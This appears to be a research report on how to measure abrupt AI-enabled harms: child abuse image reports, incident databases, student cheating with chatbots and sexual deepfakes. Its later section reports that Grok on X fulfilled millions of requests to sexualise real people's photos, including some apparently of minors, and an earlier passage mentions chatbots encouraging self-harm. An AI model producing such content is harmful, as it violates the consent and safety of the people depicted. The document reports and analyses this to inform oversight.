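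A third series comes from victims who contact Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, against 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may not have involved AI. Still, the monthly rate roughly doubled, while the IWF's monthly rate for AI images nearly tripled. Children reporting their own images and analysts searching the web are unlikely to change their habits in the same way at the same time, so the rise in 2026 is probably real.

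### Incident databases

Most kinds of AI misuse have no equivalent of NCMEC or the IWF, so researchers rely on databases of news stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticised it for recording only what journalists found newsworthy.

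According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a case enters an incident database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, makes a record and passes it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definitions. If half the cases passed each of these six stages, only one in 64 would get in. Doubling the pass rate at any one stage would double the count.

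The databases' counts also depend on how incidents are collected and recorded. The OECD's software works in four-day windows, so it may count one event as several if articles about it keep appearing. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of 5,866 submissions, so a few very active people could noticeably change the totals. Mengesha and colleagues used that database to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and got two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from a few entries that each described many people, including a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

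Driverless cars provide the best test so far of an incident database, because California requires companies to report every crash within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is perfect). Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction barely raised the correlation, so a simple delay cannot explain the mismatch. The two series were in the same phase, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance. The database also missed three of the five changes in the level of the crash reports.

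Incidents involving driverless cars took 170 days on average to reach the database. If a harm doubled every two months, a lag that long would hide about 86% of its current level. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day, but that figure leaves out cases that have not yet come to light, such as one from last month that will surface in two years.

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct deepfake counts for press attention, measured by Google searches, and for the number of tools in use, measured by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the corrected series changed level in March 2022. If the correction is right, anyone watching the raw counts noticed a year late. GitHub popularity is a weak measure of how many people use a tool, though, and deepfakes have no equivalent of a crash register to check the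 result against.

These weaknesses limit what others can conclude from the databases. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a chart from the OECD monitor in which monthly events involving AI-generated content rise significantly from 2021. Because the chart counts news coverage, it can't make up for the lack of systematic data on how common these harms are.

#### Victims who stay silent

Many cases never reach a journalist or a hotline. Bengio and colleagues report that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud and abuse. Of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025, only about 5,700 came directly from victims, though NCMEC notes that this was more than double the 2024 number.

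Surveys suggest that incident databases miss many cases. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that somebody had made deepfake intimate images of them without their consent. That is about 350 people, more than the 296 deepfake incidents of all kinds that Abraham and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database for 2017 to 2025. One incident can have many victims, and some respondents may have been mistaken about how the images were made, but these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

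The record would still show the right growth rate if the share of victims who stay silent never changed, but that share probably does change. Victims who hear that others have come forward may be more willing to report, which would make the record rise faster than the harm. When NCMEC's direct reports from victims doubled, more children may have been abused or more may have decided to report, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

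### Telling a real jump from an artefact

Recounting without the largest reporter takes minutes. If the rise mostly disappears, as it did for the CyberTipline, the next step is to ask that reporter what it changed. If the rise remains, the check is worth repeating for the second-largest reporter, since Amazon and OpenAI together filed 94% of AI-related reports in the first half of 2025.

Checking a small random sample by hand takes nearly as little work. If someone had checked 100 of Amazon's reports in early 2025, they would have had a 99% chance of finding no more than two genuine ones. NCMEC couldn't do this itself, because the reports included neither the files nor their identifying digital fingerprints. Even a large rise in reports is weak evidence of a jump in harm if the reports have too little detail for anyone to check a sample.

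An analyst should also list the dates of every change in the law, the reporting form, the detection software and the counting method, and check whether the rise begins at one of them. The OECD monitor, for example, used a different method before November 2024, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*, so a comparison across that month needs care. If the rise does begin at such a change, records that the change did not affect should show whether the harm grew as well. Plotting cases by when they happened instead of when they were reported also helps, because it spreads a cleared backlog over earlier months and removes the spike. The most recent months will always look too low on such a plot, because some of their cases have not been reported yet.

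None of these checks can find a real jump that does not yet appear in the record. To find one, an institution needs a source with a short delay and a steady chance of detection, such as an anonymous monthly survey that uses the same questions and a new random sample each time. With 1,000 people, a practice that 4% of the population has taken up would show as 4%, give or take about 1.2 points, within weeks. The same survey would be useless for a crime that one person in 10,000 commits, because most months it would find nobody.

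## Student cheating and other covert use of AI writing

The International AI Safety Report uses cheating with AI as its example of a risk that emerged abruptly. Researchers have surveyed students about AI every year since 2023, but the results depend heavily on what they asked. A student who gets a chatbot to explain a theory and a student who hands in a chatbot's essay have both used AI for assessed work, but on most courses only the second has cheated.

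### What British students admit to

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has the most useful yearly series of polls. *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) reports a poll of 1,250 undergraduates from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) report repeat polls of just over 1,000 students each. All three polls listed ways of using generative AI for assessed work and asked students which they had ever tried.

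| Share of UK undergraduates | Nov 2023 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for anything | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Have used generative AI to help with assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Have put AI text into assessed work after editing it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Have put AI text into assessed work unedited | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Think that putting in unedited AI text is acceptable | 3% | 6% | 15% |

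The share of students using AI for help with assessed work rose from almost none to half in one year and to nearly all in two, which matches the Safety Report's description. But much of that help is allowed, and some lecturers now require it. After the first year, only 3% of students had handed in unedited AI text, and that share took two more years to reach 12%.

The shares of students reporting the last two uses are not exact measures of cheating. A student who pastes in one sentence counts the same as one who pastes in a whole essay, and a few may have had permission. Editing an AI draft can also break the rules, so the 12% probably leaves out a good deal of misuse. Freeman's 2025 summary gives 18% as the share of students who had included AI text "directly", but that figure is for students who had first edited the text with a digital tool.

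The word "ever" also matters because later students had more time to try ChatGPT. A third-year student in December 2025 could have used it throughout their degree, while one in November 2023 had had access for only one year. The total would have grown even if the same number of students had first tried it each term.

A logistic curve fitted to the three poll figures for unedited text levels off at about 14% and has a takeover time of 2.7 years. If the true figures in the last two polls were 7% and 14%, which is within sampling error, the curve would level off at 35% and have a takeover time of 4.5 years. Three points are too few to determine where this kind of cheating will level off, but neither curve shows a sudden jump within a year.

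Students may also be hiding some of their AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys designed to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers have found that 20% to 34% of college students use AI to cheat. Those surveys don't show whether a student did so once or every week.

### What American teenagers report

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* reported a share of 26% in autumn 2024, double the 13% of a year earlier. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork by autumn 2025. The earlier polls asked only about ChatGPT, as The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) notes, so some of the increase from 26% to 54% must come from teenagers who use other chatbots.

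Only 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% did none of it that way. The uses that Pew asked about, such as researching a topic (48%) or solving a maths problem (43%), can be honest or dishonest. Education Week (2026) describes a father who watched his son work through a maths problem with ChatGPT and could not tell whether the chatbot was teaching his son or just giving him the answer.

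Pew also asked teenagers how common AI cheating was at their own school, and 59% thought it happened at least somewhat often. This figure measures perception, not the amount of cheating. In a school of 1,000 pupils, twenty conspicuous cheats could lead hundreds of others to give that answer. The perception still matters because social contagion depends on how common people believe a practice to be.

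### The same cheats with a new method

The most direct test of whether ChatGPT made more students cheat compares the same schools before and after its release. In *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues analysed anonymous surveys from three American high schools and found that self-reported cheating had stayed relatively stable. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after the release and again found no change.

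Lee and Pope explained their method in a 2023 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education. They ask students about particular acts, such as copying material word for word in the past month, and never ask "Do you cheat?" Pope thought that students who answer anonymously are surprisingly honest and, if anything, underreport how often they do these things.

Cheating was already common, which leaves less room for it to rise. Kappan, an American education magazine, cites research in which upwards of 80% of high school students admitted to some form of cheating. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 800 already cheat. Within a year, 200 of them switch from copying friends to using a chatbot, and ten previously honest pupils start using one too. AI cheating rises from zero to 210 pupils, but the share of pupils who cheat rises only from 80% to 81%. A teacher who counts chatbot essays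 would see a sharp rise, while Lee and Pope's survey would show almost no change in overall cheating, because nearly all the AI cheating replaced other cheating.

There are signs of this in later data. The surveys are run by Challenge Success, a Stanford-affiliated non-profit. Its *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares high school students at three points between winter 2024 and autumn 2025, with between 6,499 and 22,460 responses each time. Most kinds of cheating held steady. Students became less likely to work together when told to work alone, and slightly less likely to copy someone's homework, while unauthorised use of AI rose slightly.

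However, Challenge Success added its question about AI only in winter 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. If AI cheating jumped in the spring of 2023, the jump is missing from the series, and the slight rise it shows is only the flatter part of the curve. The samples also vary widely in size, so the mix of schools may have changed.

Students may have changed what they count as cheating. A pupil who sees a chatbot as a kind of calculator won't report it as an unauthorised aid, so answers to the same survey question could stay stable even as cheating rises.

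### Did the cheating get worse?

If most students already cheated a little, AI would cause harm by letting them cheat more often or skip more of the work. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for this in records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, rather than by asking students. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot and copy the answer from within seconds, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

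After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 27% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, but did not fall among ten-year-olds. Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems, so the fall does not continue an older trend.

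Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, using 12.2 million answers from the placement tests that American colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. In unsupervised tests, students answered word problems faster after ChatGPT's release, and their odds of answering correctly rose by 85%. On a question that half of students used to get right, that would mean about 65% now do. Students taking supervised tests did not speed up in this way.

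These results are strong evidence that many students let AI do the work when nobody is watching, but how many is harder to determine because it depends on how much time a chatbot saves. The 27% fall would require chatbot use in about one attempt in five if a chatbot cuts the time for a problem to a fifth, and in nearly half of attempts if it only halves the time. Some students may also have photographed the graph problems for a chatbot, which would make the comparison understate the change. Some teachers allow AI for practice exercises, so using it there is not always cheating.

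The students seem to have learned less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, although this estimate rests on only 6,698 answers and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Two other studies also found lower exam scores. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an experiment with about 1,000 students in which access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports that in a study of more than 26,000 Chinese high school students, AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered exam results by 20%.

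So the number of students who cheated may hardly have changed while the amount of work that students avoided rose a lot. But that amount rose steadily over almost three years, and the quarterly estimates show a widening gap rather than a sudden break.

### What universities recorded

University misconduct records rose much faster than the number of students who admit to cheating in any form. In 2025 The Guardian published data that 131 of 155 British universities supplied in response to freedom-of-information requests. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the universities proved nearly 7,000 cases of AI misconduct in 2023-24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier. Partial figures suggested a rate of about 7.5 per 1,000 in 2024-25, according to The Day After AI's *UK Universities See Surge in AI-Assisted Cheating, Cases Triple in One Year*.

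As these cases rose, proven plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 students to 15.2. If the earlier figure is for 2022-23, the combined rate barely changed, from 20.6 to 20.3 per 1,000. Students may have switched from plagiarism to AI, or investigators may have begun recording as AI misuse some essays they would once have filed under plagiarism. In 2023-24, 27% of the universities still had no separate category for AI misuse.

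Newer figures show a continued rise. DESIblitz, an online magazine, reports that the Russell Group, 24 large research universities, penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing AI in 2024-25, against about 700 the year before. The group suggested that better reporting might explain some of the rise, and seven of its members kept no record of AI cases. Differences in honesty are unlikely to explain the variation between universities. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) found that suspected cases at Glasgow rose from 36 to 130 in a year, while Queen's University Belfast had none. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists two proven cases in 2023/24 and 12 in 2024/25.

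The records can be roughly compared with HEPI's polls. Each poll took place in November or December and asked about the past, so the first mostly covers 2022-23, the second 2023-24, and so on.

| Academic year | Proven AI cases per 1,000 students | Later poll: have handed in unedited AI text, per 1,000 | Admissions per proven case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 1.6 | 30 | 19 |
| 2023-24 | 5.1 | 80 | 16 |
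| 2024-25 | about 7.5 (partial) | 120 | 16 |

The comparison is rough, because the polls count everyone who has ever done it and the universities count one year's cases. Still, the ratio of admissions to proven cases barely changed. If better detection had caused the surge in cases, that ratio should have dropped sharply. The rise in proven cases therefore probably reflects more cheating, and the universities probably catch only a small fraction of the students involved.

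School examinations in England are a useful contrast because pupils sit most of them under supervision. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* reports 5,025 cases of student malpractice of all kinds among about 17.5 million entries in summer 2025, down from 5,155 cases in 2024. Ofqual is concerned about unsupervised work, however, and its *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* singles out AI use in coursework that requires extended writing.

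### Why so little of it gets caught

AI-text detectors can miss AI writing or wrongly flag human writing, and a university that punishes students has to care about both errors. Beale (2025), in *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI*, cites a study that put detectors' accuracy at about 88%, so roughly 12% of AI text could go undetected. Beale adds that the features detectors look for are also more common in the writing of non-native English speakers.

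Suppose that a detector correctly classifies 88% of both human and AI essays, and that 12% of 10,000 essays came from a chatbot. It flags 1,056 of the 1,200 AI essays and 1,056 of the 8,800 human ones, so half of the accused students are innocent. If only 3% of essays were AI-written, as HEPI's first poll might suggest, more than four in five would be innocent. In the first case, a detector that caught as many AI essays but wrongly flagged only 1% of human ones would still accuse 88 innocent students, about 8% of those flagged.

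If universities punish students on a detector score alone, some of those punished will be innocent, but if they require more evidence, they will prove few cases. In November 2023, 1.7% of the students in HEPI's poll said that their university had wrongly accused them of using AI, while only 3% admitted to handing in unedited AI text. Some of the accused may have been lying, and other wrongly accused students may not have reported it. By December 2025, students who had never used AI for an essay told Stephenson and Armstrong that they avoided certain words in case a detector flagged them.

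Human markers do not do much better. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to the university's own exams, and 94% went undetected, The Day After AI reports. Markers tend to catch the careless cases. A professor quoted by DESIblitz looks for changing fonts and quotation marks, and had received work that credited Michelangelo with a 2017 book on the Kurds. "I'm sure the more devious students know this and edit accordingly," the professor said.

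Many students overestimated their institution's ability to spot AI work. In HEPI's first poll, 65% were confident that it could, and a year later 76% were. That confidence may have deterred more cheating than the detectors did, and it may not last.

### AI-written peer reviews

People other than students also pass off AI writing as their own. At machine learning conferences, researchers anonymously review each other's papers, usually unpaid and against a deadline. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated how much of the text in these reviews came from chatbots by late 2023.

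"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (Liang et al., 2024) estimated how much of the peer review text at several AI conferences came from AI, without judging single reviews, which avoids false accusations. The study measured how often particular words appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT and in AI-written reviews, then worked out which mixture of the two best matched the new reviews. For example, if a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 2% of the new sentences, about 10% of the new sentences are AI's. Using many words at once, the study estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of sentences, depending on the conference. The estimate for ICLR, one of the largest, was 10.6%. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

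Two years later Pangram Labs, a company that sells detection software, screened about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. It classed 21% as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. The 2023 figure is a share of sentences, not reviews. But if a fifth of reviews were entirely AI-generated, then at least about a fifth of sentences were too, so AI's share at least doubled in two years. Like the rise among students, this one was fast but took years rather than months. Some of this use was not covert, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it.

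### How far the explanation for abrupt harms fits

ChatGPT's launch made AI cheap and easy enough for nearly every student to use at the same time, which explains why half of Britain's undergraduates came to use it for help with assessed work within a year.

Handing in AI text did not spread as quickly, so price and skill were not the only barriers. The polls suggest that most students were also held back by the risk of getting caught and their own sense of what was acceptable. Both barriers have weakened. Between the last two polls, the share of students put off AI by the fear that their institution would accuse them of cheating fell from 53% to 42%, and the share put off by a ban or official discouragement fell from 31% to 21%. The share who thought it acceptable to hand in unedited AI text rose fivefold in two years.

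There is little evidence that this is social contagion, although it looks like it. Only 14% of students in the latest poll named other students' use as a reason for their own. People may underestimate how much others influence them, but the share of students whose institution provided AI tools also rose from 9% to 38% over the three polls, and a student whose university provides a chatbot may reasonably conclude that using one is fine. Staff and students may also disagree about which uses are acceptable. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (Braun and Khafizov, 2026) found that lecturers at a Russian teacher-training university supported stricter norms of responsible use than students did.

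Weak detection is the feature of this case that best fits the explanation. Universities had no reliable way to detect the misuse and no shared way to count it. If the enforcement model in the section on tipping points applied here, the low chance of being caught would by now have made cheating nearly universal. But 88% of British undergraduates say they have never handed in unedited AI text, which suggests that many students have reasons for honesty that the model leaves out.

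### How long institutions took

Universities wrote rules quickly, and a year after ChatGPT's launch, 63% of students in HEPI's poll thought their institution had a clear policy on AI in assessments. Freeman concluded in February 2024 that universities had "so far prevented an epidemic of AI-based cheating". The figures at the time supported this, but the share of students handing in unedited AI text then quadrupled.

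Assessments took longer to change. In November 2023, 9% of students said their assessment had changed significantly because of AI. A year later, nearly three fifths agreed that it had changed a lot, as did 65% in December 2025, though HEPI reworded the question after the first poll. Most students' assessments therefore changed about two years after the tool was released.

By the definition used here, the use of AI help with assessed work was abrupt or close to it, because nearly all students were using it by the time most assessments changed. Handing in AI text was not clearly abrupt, because the rate was 8% when the typical university acted. The rate kept rising afterwards, so acting in time did not stop the increase.

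EdCentral's *New HEPI Policy Note 'What UK university AI policies actually do'* reports that two in five British universities have no AI policy that students can easily find online. Some universities now use methods that need no detector. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which covers the misconduct procedures of all 140 universities, describes a system that increasingly relies on declarations, oral examinations and students' own admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Princeton has ended its 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams.

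Supervision works in the ALEKS data and is probably the strongest remedy available, but it takes staff time and rules out the long essays and projects that many courses exist to teach. Supervisors also have to keep up with the technology. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports on concern about smart glasses in the exam room in a New Zealand case that an expert called "the tip of the iceberg".

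## Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video in which software has undressed a real person, or placed them in a sexual scene, without their consent. Chatbots gave students a new way to do something most of them already did, whereas before AI few people had the skill to make convincing fake sexual pictures of real people. Making a sexual deepfake took days of specialist work in 2017, but by the end of 2025 it took only a one-line request on a social network.

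### How the barriers fell

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with film stars' faces swapped onto the performers. Copying the method required a powerful graphics card, hundreds of photographs of the target and some patience with code. The targets were nearly all famous, partly because few other people had that many photographs online. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that MrDeepfakes, which grew into one of the largest sites for such videos, opened a week after the ban.

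In June 2019 an app called DeepNude removed the need to collect photos or work with code. For $50, it turned a single picture of a clothed woman into a fake nude. After a few days of press coverage its anonymous creator withdrew it, saying people were too likely to misuse it, but copies were already circulating. By the following year a bot on the messaging service Telegram offered a similar service. The security company Sensity counted more than 100,000 women whose fake nudes the bot's users had shared publicly by the end of July 2020.

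Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users soon began adapting it to reproduce particular faces. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, nearly all of them women. The models had been downloaded about 15 million times in total. Using one took a suitable computer and some practice, but commercial "nudify" websites and bots, which multiplied in 2023, sold such images to people who had neither.

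Even customers of those sites had to take four steps, which Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) list in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*: find a capable tool, get a photograph and upload it, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere else. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok reduced these to one step, because the tool was built into the platform, the photograph was usually already there, and Grok's answer was a public post.

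| Date | What became available | Barriers that fell | Barriers that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Face-swapping software | Film-editing skill | Powerful computer, hundreds of photographs, some coding |
| June 2019 | One-photo app, withdrawn within days | Coding, photo collection | $50, later finding a copy |
| August 2022 | Open-weight image models | A developer's permission | Suitable computer, practice |
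| 2023 | Nudify sites and bots in large numbers | Computer, practice | Finding and often paying for a service, posting the result |
| December 2025 | Image editing inside X | Payment, finding a tool, separate posting | Being seen doing it |

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, distinguish harms that require skilled adaptation of an AI tool from harms that a public product allows "out of the box", citing Grok as the example. The first four rows of the table show a gradual shift from the first kind to the second.

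As the barriers fell, the targets changed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images for them, and found that 56% of targets were not celebrities, rising to 60% for videos. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro labelled 1,000 opening posts from the same board by hand and found that 86% were requests for fake sexual images. Requesters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate. Some of these requests are a substitute for Photoshop edits, which users of the board were asking each other for long before AI could do the job.

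### Counting visitors and victims

In 2023, Graphika, a company that maps online networks, tried to measure the nudify trade through its advertising. It counted posts and comments on Reddit and X that contained referral links to 34 providers. These links earn the poster a reward for each new customer. The count rose 25-fold, from 1,280 in 2022 to more than 32,100 in 2023. The providers' websites had 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

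The number of links is a poor measure of use because referral schemes pay people to post them. A few spammers could have produced thousands, and links will jump when a site starts paying commission, even if it gains no customers. The number of visitors is closer to the harm, although it includes people who left without using the site. WIRED reported in July 2025 on an analysis of 85 nudify sites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, fewer than Graphika found on less than half as many sites. Demand for the websites may have levelled off by then, or users may have moved to phone apps and Telegram bots, which these visitor counts leave out.

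In a ten-country survey, 2.2% of adults reported being victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted to making such images, sharing them or threatening to. Respondents reported both experiences in several countries, including some with specific laws against sexual deepfakes.

Rates among teenagers look higher. Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. About 6% said that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight knew a victim. Only 2%, or about 24 people, admitted to making one, which is too few to support detailed claims about who makes them. In a 2023 Thorn survey, about one in ten children aged 9 to 17 said that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. The two surveys used different questions and age groups, so they don't show a trend.

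The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, found that 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in 2023-24. That figure mostly measures how far news spreads, as do teenagers' impressions of cheating at their schools. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the previous year, and that in some of those countries the rate was one child in 25. UNICEF's figure covers a single year, so repeating the survey would show whether the rate is rising. This is harder to tell from most of the other surveys, because their questions are about whether something has ever happened.

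So the harm was common among teenagers within about two years of the nudify sites' spread, but the surveys are too few and too different from one another to estimate a takeover time. Researchers have daily counts for Grok.

### Grok on X, December 2025 and January 2026

xAI, the company that owns X and makes Grok, had allowed adult content on Grok's separate website since August 2025. On X itself, anyone could mention Grok in a reply and get a public answer. Journalists at The Quint searched X for requests to undress people in photographs. The first recent one that Grok had fulfilled dated from 17 December, more appeared on the 27th, and by the 30th there were hundreds. According to The Independent, X presented users with a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December. Fortune (2026) dates the surge to the moment when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to change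 pictures that other people had posted. On 31 December Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of Musk in a bikini.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering for content. About 95% were replies, nearly all by someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the posts were requests for an image. In a separate set of 20,000 images that Grok made that week, 53% showed people in underwear, swimwear or similar, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger.

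Victims therefore often found the images underneath their own posts. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that by New Year's Day two strangers had altered a photograph of a 23-year-old student with a boyfriend. The student and friends reported the images to X and got no reply.

#### How many images

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to show that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days to 30 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold rise. They then used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million,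 were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point, and it scales up to about 3 million images. The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, though sampling error alone allows anything from about 19,000 to 28,000.

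The 3 million estimate is higher than the 1.8 million one mostly because the CCDH used a broader definition, counting men and children as well as women, and anybody in underwear or swimwear. Neither count could distinguish consensual images from non-consensual ones. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, noticed that a sizeable share of the visible requests came from adult performers who wanted attention and asked Grok to edit their own pictures. The number of non-consensual images on X was therefore lower than the totals, by an unknown amount. But both counts leave out everything that people made privately on Grok's website and app.

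Other estimates from the same fortnight were far lower. Converting them all to an hourly rate shows why.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images or requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, a detection company | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | about 60 |
| Reuters | ten minutes on 2 January | Requests to put somebody in a bikini | about 610 |
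| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive images | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | All sexualised images | about 11,400 |

Copyleaks saw only part of Grok's image stream and called its estimate conservative. Reuters, cited in Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*, counted one type of request over ten minutes. The estimates based on all or nearly all of Grok's images agree within a factor of two. Indicator reported Oh's figure of 6,700 as a daily total, but The Star reported it as an hourly rate. The hourly rate must be right, since the daily total would be about 30 times smaller than the Times estimate.

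Oh found that five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The Times estimate implies that Grok produced that many images in a little over five hours, though videos take more work than still images.

### Easier to do, or easier to see others doing

At the end of December, people became able to sexualise somebody's photograph with one free request, and everyone on X could now see others making those requests. Either change alone could have produced a surge.

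The CCDH's total begins two days before the Times count, so subtracting one from the other leaves between 120,000 and 220,000 images for 29 and 30 December, or 60,000 to 110,000 a day. The Times figure for the earlier period then implies 13,000 to 27,000 a day during the previous week. If these estimates are roughly right, the editing feature alone explains a rise of around fourfold, and publicity explains roughly another sixfold rise from 31 December, when Musk's post appeared. The calculation is fragile, because the totals come from separate counts and a 5% mismatch between them would wipe out the difference.

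A post from the owner of X reaches millions of people at once, as an advertisement would, so in the Bass model it belongs with p (outside influence) rather than q (imitation). The hundreds of requests before 31 December look more like imitation, though The Quint could find only those that X's search function returned.

For four months, Grok's own website had let users make images more explicit than those Grok made on X, with little more effort, and no comparable outcry followed. This suggests that visibility mattered, since users of the website couldn't see what others made. The evidence is weak, however, because nobody outside xAI could count the images made there, so a private surge might have gone unrecorded.

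Seeing others use Grok this way could have taught people that the feature existed, that Grok would comply, and that thousands of others had gone unpunished. Some experienced abusers thought the crowd was bad for them. Indicator quotes one on Telegram who complained that too many people using Grok under women's posts would ruin it, and that it "should be done in private groups".

### What happened after X restricted the feature

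X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers around 9 January. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that subscribers had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them after it. If subscribers had continued at the same rate and nobody else had signed up, volume would have dropped by 78% to around 108,000 images a day, still three times the daily average for the nine days before Musk's post.

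The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell in AI Forensics' samples, from about half around New Year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall can't easily explain this drop, because subscribers faced no new cost. Either xAI had quietly added safeguards, as AI Forensics infers, or subscribers became more cautious once governments were investigating. A day or so after the last of these samples, X announced that it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account on X to edit real people into revealing clothing.

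To measure how often Grok still made sexual images of real people, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with it between 19 February and 27 March 2026, sampled at random times of day. They could still retrieve a Grok image from 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 of those as fulfilled requests for sexual images of a real person, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The remaining 1,469 are 2.94% of the conversations with a retrievable image, and about one in 1,400 of all the conversations collected.

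The real fall was probably smaller than the drop from 53% or 65% to 3% suggests, because Bouchaud and the CCDH counted anyone in revealing clothes, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues also could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules. But even if all of these had been abusive, the share would have stayed below 6%. Image-making had also become much rarer. Only 2.5% of the conversations contained a Grok image, whereas at least a quarter of mentions in late December had asked for one.

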